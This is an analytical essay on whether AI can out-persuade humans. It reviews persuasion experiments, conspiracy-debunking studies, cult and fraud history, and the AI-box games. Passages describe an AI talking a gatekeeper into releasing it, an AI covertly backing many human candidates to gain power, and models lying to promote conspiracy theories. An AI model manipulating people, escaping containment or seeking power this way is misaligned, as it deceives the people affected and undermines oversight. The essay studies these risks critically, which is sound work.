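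The results support only the first half of Stafford's view. People responded to information but were bad at telling whether it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the target's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely linked to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effects better than the number of accurate claims did.

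This doesn't mean that people will believe anything. The AI was arguing for mainstream policy proposals, and its errors may often have been small, such as a wrong percentage, and not have affected the argument. In the quiz, where the persuader was often arguing for something entirely false, people did become more skeptical of Claude. But someone in a quick conversation can hardly check 37 claims. The evidence limits what a persuader can say only if somebody checks the claims against it, and targets mostly did not. The AI's accuracy then depends mainly on the people who build and instruct it. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

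### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked targets from the three attitude experiments to rate the same proposals again. The 2,782 who responded had talked to a persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

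Months later, AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The remaining lead makes it less likely that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would remember to do so by then. In addition, 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of humans' effect, which counts against the idea that AI overwhelmed people with text and produced only a shallow change that faded faster than usual. However, these percentages are imprecise, and the follow-up was not preregistered.

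A shift of 1.9 pp is large for a single 15-minute conversation held months earlier, about a policy the person had probably hardly thought about since, but it is only about a seventh of the headline figure. An organization that wanted to keep opinion shifted by 10 pp would have to talk to people repeatedly, and these experiments do not show whether the effects of those conversations would add up.

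### Superhuman skill or superhuman speed?

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "definitive" for persuasion by text and noted that humans match the AI only when it is under "artificial constraints". In one sense this is clearly right, because people who use AI to persuade don't have to slow it down to human typing speed. For a text conversation with a willing stranger, AI is now clearly the more effective persuader.

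But the test with the slowed AI is more useful for predicting what will happen elsewhere. If AI had won with a technique humans can't match, it should have kept its advantage when its speed was limited, and it didn't. That makes the result less alarming than "superhuman persuasion" sounds, and the experiments provide no evidence that AI has found new weaknesses in human psychology.

Even at human speed, AI was as persuasive as coached elite debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about 16 hours in paid preparation, and about twice as persuasive as a random member of the public. These results are best described as elite human skill combined with superhuman speed. Producing dozens of relevant claims at once, on any subject and in reply to what the target has just written, is also an ability no human has.

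Because speed contributes to AI's lead, that lead might shrink in spoken conversation. At an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say almost 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, while an AI would have to slow down enough for the listener to follow. Much of the AI's advantage in volume would disappear. Human persuaders might also gain from their voice and presence, though perhaps not much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The 5-percentage-point lead in typed conversation therefore may not carry over to a phone call or a meeting.

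The rules of the experiment also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in several hundred words from a file of prepared answers. This might narrow the gap, although prepared text would fit the conversation less well. A campaign worker could also let an AI write the answers, but then it would be hard to say whether the human or the AI was the persuader.

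Techdirt expects AI to become even more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. More knowledge might help, but replies already arrive in less than a second, so making them faster would add little. Most people take over a minute to read 294 words, so the reader's attention is now the bottleneck. Future gains would have to come from choosing better claims or presenting them better, which is closer to what people usually mean by skill.

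The targets were paid volunteers, which may matter more than any of this. Stafford suspects that 14 minutes of sincere attention is far more than most people give to opposing views in daily life, which is one reason large effects in experiments need not produce large effects in politics. The researchers also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters and canvassers.

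Finally, every persuader in these experiments was a stranger to the target, without the trust that a friend or a doctor already has. A friend who writes "don't vote for this, it would close my clinic" makes only one claim, but it may persuade the target more than the AI's 37 claims do.

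## What do exceptional human persuaders prove?

Many people who expect superhuman persuasion argue from history as well as from experiments. Some humans have talked others into giving up their savings, their careers or even their lives, and a machine could presumably learn whatever those humans did. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because a case of it already exists. It has four steps:

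1. Some people have moved others to extreme commitments by talking to them.
2. Their ability has a physical basis, so a machine could in principle match it.
3. A machine could learn the methods of many such people and use whichever suits the target.
4. It could therefore out-persuade any single human.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls persuasion a "normal, non-magical human skill" and lists people who excelled at different kinds of it, including Bill Clinton, Otto von Bismarck, Steve Jobs and Taylor Swift. Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI could at the very least combine their skills.

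One believer in the idea wrote in an online forum that "most people are susceptible to someone", so an AI with "the convex hull of human persuasion ability" would succeed most of the time. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. Suppose each point is a persuader, plotted by charm and quality of argument. If one persuader scores 10 for charm and 2 for argument, and another scores 2 and 10, the hull contains a blend of the two who scores 6 on both, but nobody who scores 10 on both.

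Taken literally, the hull contains only mixtures of existing talents. The commenter seems to mean an AI that can act like either persuader and choose whichever one the target would fall for, which would be more useful than a mixture.

Few people dispute that the ability has a physical basis. But knowing that an ability is possible doesn't tell us when a machine will have it. Birds showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane. Part of the ability may also lie outside the brain, in a voice, a face or a shared history with the listener. Most of the dispute is about whether talk achieved what people credit it with (the first step) and whether combining different persuaders' methods would make them more effective (the third).

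### A thousand workshop guests

The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954, once looked like strong evidence for the power of persuasion. By the 1970s, well-educated young Westerners were leaving promising careers to sell flowers in the street for the church and marry near-strangers. Many parents concluded that the church had brainwashed their children. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap the converts and hold them until they gave up their faith.

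Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the brainwashing theory by counting the people who did not join. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker writes that she tracked over a thousand people who accepted invitations to live-in workshops around London in 1979. Ninety percent did not become members, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. A review of her research in The Spectator (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

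To get this result, the hosts never left a guest alone and showered everyone with attention. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. According to The New York Review of Books, an American recruit, Chris Edwards, could phone home only while another member listened in. Edwards was a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group.

A 4% success rate is low for a supposedly irresistible technique but high for a commitment as large as giving up a career. AI has produced much smaller changes in experiments, such as a few points on a scale or a few pence for charity. But the workshop guests had all accepted an invitation to spend days with a religious group, so they were not typical Londoners. If, for example, one in 50 of the people whom recruiters approached went on to a workshop, the church would have kept 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.08% of those it approached,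 or 8 in 10,000.

The guests who joined also got something they wanted. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, argues that the movement offered young people something they felt, or could easily come to feel, was missing from their lives. What was missing varied from person to person, but for many it was the religious teaching itself. This somewhat supports the idea that a persuader who can offer different things to different people will win more of them.

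The church seemed far more successful than it was. When Barker mentioned on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, many indignant listeners contacted the station. Across the West, membership probably never exceeded a few thousand in the late 1970s and 1980s. The church seemed larger because members spent long hours in busy streets, where they were easy to see, and because people were more likely to count converts than those who left. In a survey of just over a thousand Americans in the late 1970s, only 3% had not heard of Moon, but only 1% said they admired him.

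### What else the leaders had

Jim Jones is the usual example of a more powerful cult leader. About a thousand of his followers moved from the United States to Jonestown, a remote settlement in Guyana, where his staff held their passports and censored their mail. More than 900 people died in November 1978, most of them by poison and on his orders. About a third of the dead were children, who were killed by adults. Armed guards stood nearby. On a recording of the final meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues for staying alive while others shout her down.

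Jones had persuaded people to join him and follow him abroad, mostly by talking. But the deaths show the power of isolation, group pressure and guns at least as much as the power of talk. An AI would need people on the ground to recreate those conditions.

Successful fraud requires less force but often a lot of preparation. In 2008, Bernard Madoff's clients believed they had about $65 billion invested with him, and almost none of it existed. Their trust rested on more than smooth talk. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock market, friends recommended him to each other, and for years he paid withdrawals on demand and sent statements showing steady profits. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suggests that people's sense of whom to trust may be especially easy to manipulate, and that this may be part of what happens in cults. That would fit Madoff too, since his clients did not examine the investments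 themselves.

The most common example among political leaders is Adolf Hitler, who joined a party with a few dozen members in 1919 and became chancellor of Germany in 1933. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew an estimated 4.5 million or more people. Hitler chose his venues strategically, so the party might have done well in those places even if he had not visited. Selb and Munzert therefore compared changes in the Nazi vote in the places he visited with changes in places where a visit had been about equally likely.

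Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi Party's results, even as its share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932. The only exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign.

Hitler's famous rallies, which people often cite as proof of his gift for persuasion, apparently did little to win votes where he held them. This doesn't prove that he was a poor persuader. The method would miss any effect that newspapers spread evenly across the country, and it can't show how he won over the activists and politicians around him.

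Control of institutions may have mattered more. Selb and Munzert cite research finding that before 1933, when radio mostly supported the government, places with more exposure to it gave the Nazis less support. The relationship reversed soon after the party took control of the mass media.

### Changing the minds of opponents

Daryl Davis is a better example of persuasion by conversation alone. Davis, a Black American musician, has befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan since the 1980s. By his own count, 40 to 60 people left the Klan directly because of him and more than 200 indirectly. He did not isolate or threaten anyone, and the people he talked to began as committed opponents.

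This record is hard to turn into a success rate because there seems to be no count of the members Davis met who stayed in the Klan. Some of those who left might have done so anyway, and a Klansman who agrees to sit down with a Black musician may already be more open to change than the rest. The friendships could also take years. Getting to know Davis gave Klansmen a reason to doubt what they believed about Black people, and an AI that copied his words could not give them that reason.

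Field experiments on deep canvassing do have success rates and control groups. Canvassers using this method ask voters about their own experiences, listen without judging and share stories from their own lives. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 1,825 Florida voters through a survey, and 501 of them answered the door to a canvasser. Some of the 501 talked with the canvasser for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and the others talked about recycling. The first group was less prejudiced afterwards, and the difference lasted at least three months.

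In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In one experiment, canvassers who used only arguments had no effect on attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. Those who also exchanged personal stories with voters shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. That is 2 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25 points.

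This is one of the few direct tests of combining methods, and the combination did better than arguments alone. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders who relied on stories and listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The best approach may therefore depend on the issue, which would favor a persuader who has mastered several approaches. Still, the gain from combining methods was small. Deep canvassing is among the best-tested ways of changing a stranger's deeper attitudes, and it falls far short of turning most opponents into supporters.

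### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. People kept telling him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its builders kept it in a "box", a sealed computer with only a text channel to the outside. He replied that the AI would persuade someone to let it out. To support this, he played the AI in a private text chat with a doubter, who played the gatekeeper.

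Yudkowsky wrote down full rules after the second game and said he had followed his side of them in both games. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours but may resist in any way, including stepping out of character or simply refusing to be persuaded. The person playing the AI may lie or make threats within the story but may not offer real money. A release counts only if the gatekeeper agrees to it knowingly and willingly. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree.

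In the first game, in March 2002, Nathan Russell stood to win $10 by keeping the AI in the box. In the second, that July, David McFadzean stood to win $20. Both let the AI out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

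Three wins out of five give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 15% to 95%. The players were also not a random sample. During the early games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favored boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He thought the later opponents were mostly curious. The defeats could reflect this difference, the larger sums at stake, or luck.

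Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts, so nobody outside the games knows what he said. His reason was that people would read the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them. He is probably right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper who releases an imaginary AI loses some money at most and puts nobody in danger. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

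Yudkowsky isn't the only person who can win as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one player's account of giving in to someone else. But gatekeepers who hold out have less to write about, so the published accounts may overstate how often the AI wins.

More than once in these games, a human used only a text chat to persuade a determined person to reverse a decision. This counts against the common belief that it can't be done, at least in a game. But the rules removed the most obvious defenses, since a real gatekeeper could end the conversation or ask a colleague.

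### How luck can look like genius

The most famous persuaders are a biased sample, because failed prophets and demagogues rarely get biographies. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark observes that almost all new religious groups are "doomed to obscurity from the start" and concludes that sociologists who want to know how religions rise should study the ones that did. This approach makes sense for understanding growth, but it is a poor way to measure a founder's skill, since the founders who failed may have been just as skilled.

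Suppose 10,000 equally persuasive people each want to lead a mass movement. Each must get through ten turning points, such as winning the first hundred followers, surviving a split or avoiding prison, with a 50% chance each time. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten people will succeed. Their followers will probably see ten successes in a row as proof of genius, although these leaders were no more persuasive than the people who failed.

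Skill does vary, so suppose that 100 of the 10,000 candidates are gifted and have a 70% chance of success at each turning point. Their chance of getting through all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, about 29 times as high as everyone else's. About three of them should succeed, along with nearly ten of the 9,900 ordinary candidates. The gifted make up 1% of the candidates but about 23% of the winners. A spectacular career is evidence of talent in this example, even though most of the winners are ordinary people who got lucky.

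Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached elite debaters were only about twice as persuasive as random members of the public. This narrow spread is consistent with a large role for luck and circumstances. But they did not test any cult leaders, and someone like Jones may have needed months with a person, or a crowd, to have much effect.

A leader's personal appeal also cannot explain growth that continues long after the leader's death. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) attributes the growth of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints to what it teaches, how it teaches, and its organizational and social capacities. Its founder, Joseph Smith, had been dead for about 150 years by then. An AI could imitate everything Smith said and still lack missionaries, congregations and families who raise their children in the faith.

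### Can one persuader combine them all?

How much an AI would gain by combining the methods of several human persuaders depends on whether they win over different people. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of the population. If no two appeal to the same person, an AI with all their methods could win over everyone. If their successes are independent of each other, it could win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten succeed with the same easily led tenth of the population, it could still win over only 10%.

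Even the first two figures assume that the AI knows which method to use on each person. If it picks a method at random and gets a single chance, it persuades 10% of people, the same as each of the ten humans. It might try another method after the first fails, but by then the person may be suspicious or gone.

Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for serious commitments. The forum commenter's claim that most people are susceptible to someone is plausible, since people who laugh at one guru often admire another. But Barker's findings leave a lot of room for doubt, because 90% of the guests said no even though they had volunteered for a workshop, faced many different hosts and heard both religious arguments and flattery.

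Some strengths also can't be combined in one speaker. A persuader can't be both a stern prophet and an easygoing friend to the same person, or be known for blunt honesty while flattering everyone. Other strengths come from a persuader's position or existing audience rather than skill. Bismarck had the Prussian state behind him, and much of Taylor Swift's influence comes from fans who have listened to her for years. An AI that learned her manner would not gain those fans.

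An AI can partly get around this by being a prophet to one person and a friend to another in separate private conversations. This would be harder for an AI acting as a public figure, since everyone would see the same speeches and could compare notes. So the combination argument is more convincing for persuading individuals in private than for leading a mass movement, although its most dramatic examples come from mass movements.

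### Pushback and patience

Persuaders who seek power also face organized resistance. Some skeptics compare power to a stock market, where any easy profit disappears once other traders notice it. A new persuasion technique may work well at first, but rivals will copy it, governments will ban it and the public will grow wary. These reactions add to epistemic vigilance, the ordinary habit of checking who is speaking and whether a claim is plausible.

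Hitler's career offers evidence for both sides. After he gave an inflammatory speech in February 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public for two years, and many other German states, including Prussia, followed. According to Selb and Munzert, attendance at Nazi meetings fell sharply and the party did badly in several state elections. This apparent success led the authorities to conclude that Hitler was no longer a threat, and Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927.

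Efforts to counter persuasion can also backfire. Barker found that Unification Church members kidnapped by deprogrammers often returned to the church more fanatical than before, although most would probably have left on their own.

People who worry about AI answer the market comparison by arguing that an AI could support many ambitious humans instead of seeking power in its own name. It could advise them, drop those who fail and wait for a crisis that makes people receptive, as Lenin waited until the First World War gave him his chance. If success depends heavily on luck, a patient persuader can improve its odds by making more attempts.

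The example of the ten turning points shows how strong this reply could be. If an AI backed 100 gifted candidates, each with a 2.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. Even with 100 ordinary candidates, it would be about 9%, compared with 0.1% for a single one. The AI wouldn't need to be more persuasive than a human to do this, but it would need to recruit and coordinate the candidates.

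But this calculation assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently. They might compete for the same office and voters, and if one were exposed as an AI's front, people would look closely at the others. A winner might also stop listening to the AI, since the winner would then control the police and the AI might not. Backing many people therefore raises the chance that one of them will gain power more than it raises the chance that the AI will.

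### A lower bound, and for whom

Barnes treats what the most charismatic humans can do, given plenty of time with a person and information about that person, as a "lower bound for what's possible", meaning that AI should eventually be able to do at least as well. Barnes expects this bound to be quite high, but the documented cases suggest that it is high for some targets and low for others.

Persuasion succeeds most often with people who come forward and stay. The hosts of the Unification Church's workshops were ordinary enthusiasts, and about 1 in 25 of their guests gave up normal life for two years or more. If an AI could match that rate with a million volunteers, it would gain 40,000 full-time followers without being more persuasive than the hosts. It is unclear whether an AI could do this, because the hosts had shared meals, constant company and a community to join.

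The best evidence on persuading strangers who did not ask to be persuaded comes from canvassing, where a good conversation shifts attitudes by a couple of points for a few months. Committed opponents can change completely, as some of Davis's friends did, but nobody knows how often. There is little evidence on persuading a particular person who has firmly decided to refuse beyond a handful of games whose transcripts remain secret, and these show only that success is possible.

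None of these people could persuade almost everyone to act against their own interests, so an AI that could would be doing something no human has done. An AI might do this by combining human methods, but only if different persuaders win over different people. Researchers could test this by having the same volunteers talk to several very different persuaders, each about a different issue, and checking whether the people who resist one also resist the others.

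## What does tireless, adaptive conversation add?

Someone writing a leaflet against a new bus lane has to guess why readers want the lane, but in conversation a persuader can ask them. If a supporter mainly wants to get to a hospital job on time, the persuader can skip the lane's cost and talk about other ways to speed up that journey. If this annoys the supporter, the persuader can try a different approach or come back next week.

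Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that a chatbot can ask questions, store the answers, and hold an argument back until it knows enough to present it well. It might adapt to someone within a single conversation, or gain influence over months by becoming a familiar adviser or companion. It could do all of this with millions of people at once. However, we can learn little about long-term influence from evidence about single conversations.

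### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists believed that facts could do little to change conspiracy beliefs, because these beliefs satisfy needs such as certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts presented to believers had been too generic. Two people who think the government faked the Moon landing may have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither.

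The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each belief into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which had read their explanation and tried to change their mind. The control group talked to it about something else. The conversations lasted about eight minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

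Belief fell by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would end at 64, still inclined to believe the theory. The persuasive effect was 16.8 percentage points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was less than half the average.

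In the first study, belief had not significantly rebounded when researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers, AI's effect on policy attitudes faded much more, but the follow-up came later, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. People may also hold on to doubts about a specific piece of evidence longer than a new opinion about a policy they rarely think about.

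By mid-June 2026, the journal *Science* had attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the paper and its analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and the journal was still evaluating them. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he had reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments. Some of the published figures may change, but those experiments also support the basic finding.

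### Was it the conversation or the facts?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations worked, changing one feature at a time. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and told others that they were about to have a debate. For other groups, they instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, or to write shorter replies, which came out roughly half as long. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect. The AI did substantially worse only when it was instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

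The effect also held up when the AI sent a single message instead of having a conversation. But participants had already explained their belief and their reasons for it, and the AI tailored the message to each of them. Those explanations may therefore have mattered a great deal, and the later back-and-forth may have added little.

The researchers planned the first experiment to be large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, so it could easily have missed a feature that contributed a fifth of the effect.

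A message that doesn't respond to the individual reader does much worse than a conversation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy either discussed it with an AI, read a fixed list of the known facts, or chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by only about 1 point.

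The AI did adapt to how little anyone knew about the man who shot at Trump. Compared with conversations about older conspiracy theories, it used fewer facts and logical arguments, asked more questions, and more often stressed how much was still unknown. The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people less conspiratorial in general. Two months later, participants who had debated the Trump theory with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting.

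Research on political opinions conflicts on whether dialogue makes persuasion more effective. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that neither customized messages nor deep conversations seemed to work better than one basic argument. But in the experiment with 19 models, conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message. One possible explanation is that conspiracy believers in these studies stated their reasons at the start, whereas someone with a vague opinion about a policy may reveal what matters to them only as the conversation goes on.

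In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher at the university says that human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the other person. The AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. AI's lead in persuasion therefore does not seem to come from listening better, and it is weak evidence for the advantage in adaptive conversation that people often claim for AI. But if AI can persuade better than people while being worse at asking questions, it may have room to improve.

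*Just the Facts* suggests that humans might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. Few people can recall the relevant details of any conspiracy theory a stranger mentions, but an AI can do so in seconds. This fits the finding that the AI beat debaters only when it could write much more than they did.

An AI that can find relevant facts won't necessarily use them honestly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue either for or against it. When allowed to lie, several leading models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it.

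The truth still had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced very large changes in belief more often than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

### Voters in three countries

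Elections are a different kind of test because the AI has to change a preference, which no single fact can disprove. In December 2025, *Nature* published a study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *Scientific American*, more than 2,000 adults in the American part rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for one of the two, and then rated their preference again.

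The AI moved Americans a couple of points toward its candidate, and many still felt persuaded a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the effect was not huge but substantially larger than one would expect from campaign ads.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where roughly 1 in 10 voters said the conversation had moved them from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review. Many Americans had held firm opinions about Trump for years, which may have made them harder to move. But the elections also differed in their candidates, issues and timing, so the study cannot show why the effects differed.

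These voters apparently responded more to information than to psychological insight. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, attributes the effects to the amount of information the AI provided, some of it made up, rather than to arguments tailored to each voter's personality. In the American experiment, the AI's most common strategies were politeness and evidence, as Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive*, although the researchers had instructed it to make a respectful case based on arguments. The study shows that a chatbot can sway some voters in a real contest, but not that it did so by learning what each of them cared about.

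### Arguing back less

Conversation may also help AI persuade people because of how they treat AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to a chatbot, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

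People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind, either because it has no real opinions or because someone has programmed them in. People who see little point in trying to win it over put less effort into defending their own view and become more open to the other one.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to opposing messages they believed came from AI. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was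 more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

But telling people that they are talking to an AI does not always make them easier to persuade. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which debunking worked whether or not people recognized the AI as an AI. Tech Policy Press describes another experiment in which people changed their beliefs more when they thought the AI was a human expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT.

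These results may be compatible. Tomaino compared a chatbot with an ordinary participant, whom people feel freer to contradict than they would an expert. The subject could also matter, because arguing back may protect a preference about when to exercise better than it protects a factual belief from strong evidence. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that they were in a debate did not substantially reduce the effect.

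If Tomaino is right, this advantage comes from people's assumptions about AI and requires no skill. It could shrink as people use chatbots that visibly change their answers when someone objects. It also complicates the idea that chatbots should always identify themselves as AI, since doing so might lower people's resistance on some topics.

### Everyday conversations

Most people who use a chatbot want advice or information, and nobody has told it to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what chatbots do in such cases. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of hard subjects, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. An AI played the user in 15 styles, such as asking for advice, venting or arguing. Another AI checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

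Models that were not instructed to persuade used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies to Reddit posts. Of 372 popular human comments on the same posts, 63% used at least one. The models made a logical appeal in 69% of replies, compared with 23% of the human comments. Humans relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony.

The first figure sounds more alarming than it should, because the list of techniques includes giving reasons and encouraging people. A chatbot that avoided all 40 would be little use to someone asking for advice. The audit also involved no real users, so it cannot show whether any of these replies would have changed someone's mind.

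The models in the audit adapted their techniques to the subject, offering encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health compared with 20% overall. But they used much the same mix of techniques whether the simulated user was friendly, emotional or argumentative. This falls well short of noticing resistance and changing approach, although these models had not been told to persuade anyone.

Explicit instructions to persuade made the models more likely to frame an issue to favor a conclusion. Replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about a fifth of the total to less than 4%. This is one measurable difference between a chatbot that influences people incidentally and one directed toward a particular result.

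Chatbots can also defend a position that nobody asked them to take. In a study reported by MIT Sloan, consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned an AI's answer to a business problem, and the harder they challenged it, the harder it defended that answer. This persistence could mislead someone whose objection was correct. It would also reinforce the belief, held by Tomaino's participants, that arguing with an AI is pointless.

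### Could time replace skill?

All of these conversations were short. Barnes suggests in *Risks from AI persuasion* that an AI with ordinary skill could match a spouse's influence, but this depends on far more contact. Half an hour a day with a chatbot adds up to more than 180 hours a year, about 730 times as long as a 15-minute experiment.

Besides this influence, Barnes's test for an AI companion requires half of its users to bond emotionally with it within months and want to keep talking to it. Its makers must also be able to choose which opinions it conveys, which would turn companionship into a tool for persuasion.

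The comparison with a spouse has weaknesses. Barnes concedes that data on how much partners influence each other are hard to get. Couples who agree about politics may have agreed before they met. Spouses also share money, children and friends, so they have more to lose from constant disagreement than someone who can close an app. An AI could earn trust by giving good advice about things people can check, but this takes time. Barnes expects such products to take several years to spread and have an impact, so the argument matters mainly if AI doesn't become far more capable in other ways first.

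Whether time can replace skill also depends on how the effects of many conversations add up. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone 5 points toward a position, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The total eventually levels off at 5 / (1 − *r*) points. That is 25 points if 80% survives each week, but only about 6 if 20% does, roughly 1 point more than after the first conversation.

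This calculation assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. If the AI runs short of good arguments and each conversation moves the person half as far as the last, the total cannot exceed 10 points, even if none of the effect fades. A companion might avoid this limit if growing trust made its later arguments more effective. To estimate a companion's influence, researchers therefore need to measure how much of the effect lasts between conversations and whether later conversations are more or less persuasive.

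In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety, with the same topic and model throughout. After every conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the AI had changed their opinion.

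Most people's opinions changed little. Those with strong convictions rarely became much less convinced, although many said the AI had influenced them somewhat. People who trusted AI more reported larger changes of opinion.

This is some evidence against rapid accumulation, but the study did not measure whether effects compound. Everyone had four conversations, so there is no comparison with people who had one or none. Participants reported their own outcomes, and the website offered them ready-made replies that challenged the AI's claims. Four scheduled sessions also differ greatly from choosing to talk to an AI companion every evening. Poungpeth and colleagues cite a longer randomized trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues from 2025, but that trial measured psychosocial effects.

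None of these studies shows whether persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. A direct test could randomly assign people to have one, five or twenty conversations with an AI that argues for the same position, while control groups have the same number of neutral conversations. A survey a month after the last conversation would show whether the extra conversations had a lasting effect.

### Delusions and directed persuasion

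The most dramatic reports about long chatbot use concern delusions. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who, over weeks of intense use, became convinced that they had made a historic discovery or that their chatbot was a conscious being with a special message for them. Some neglected their work and families as a result.

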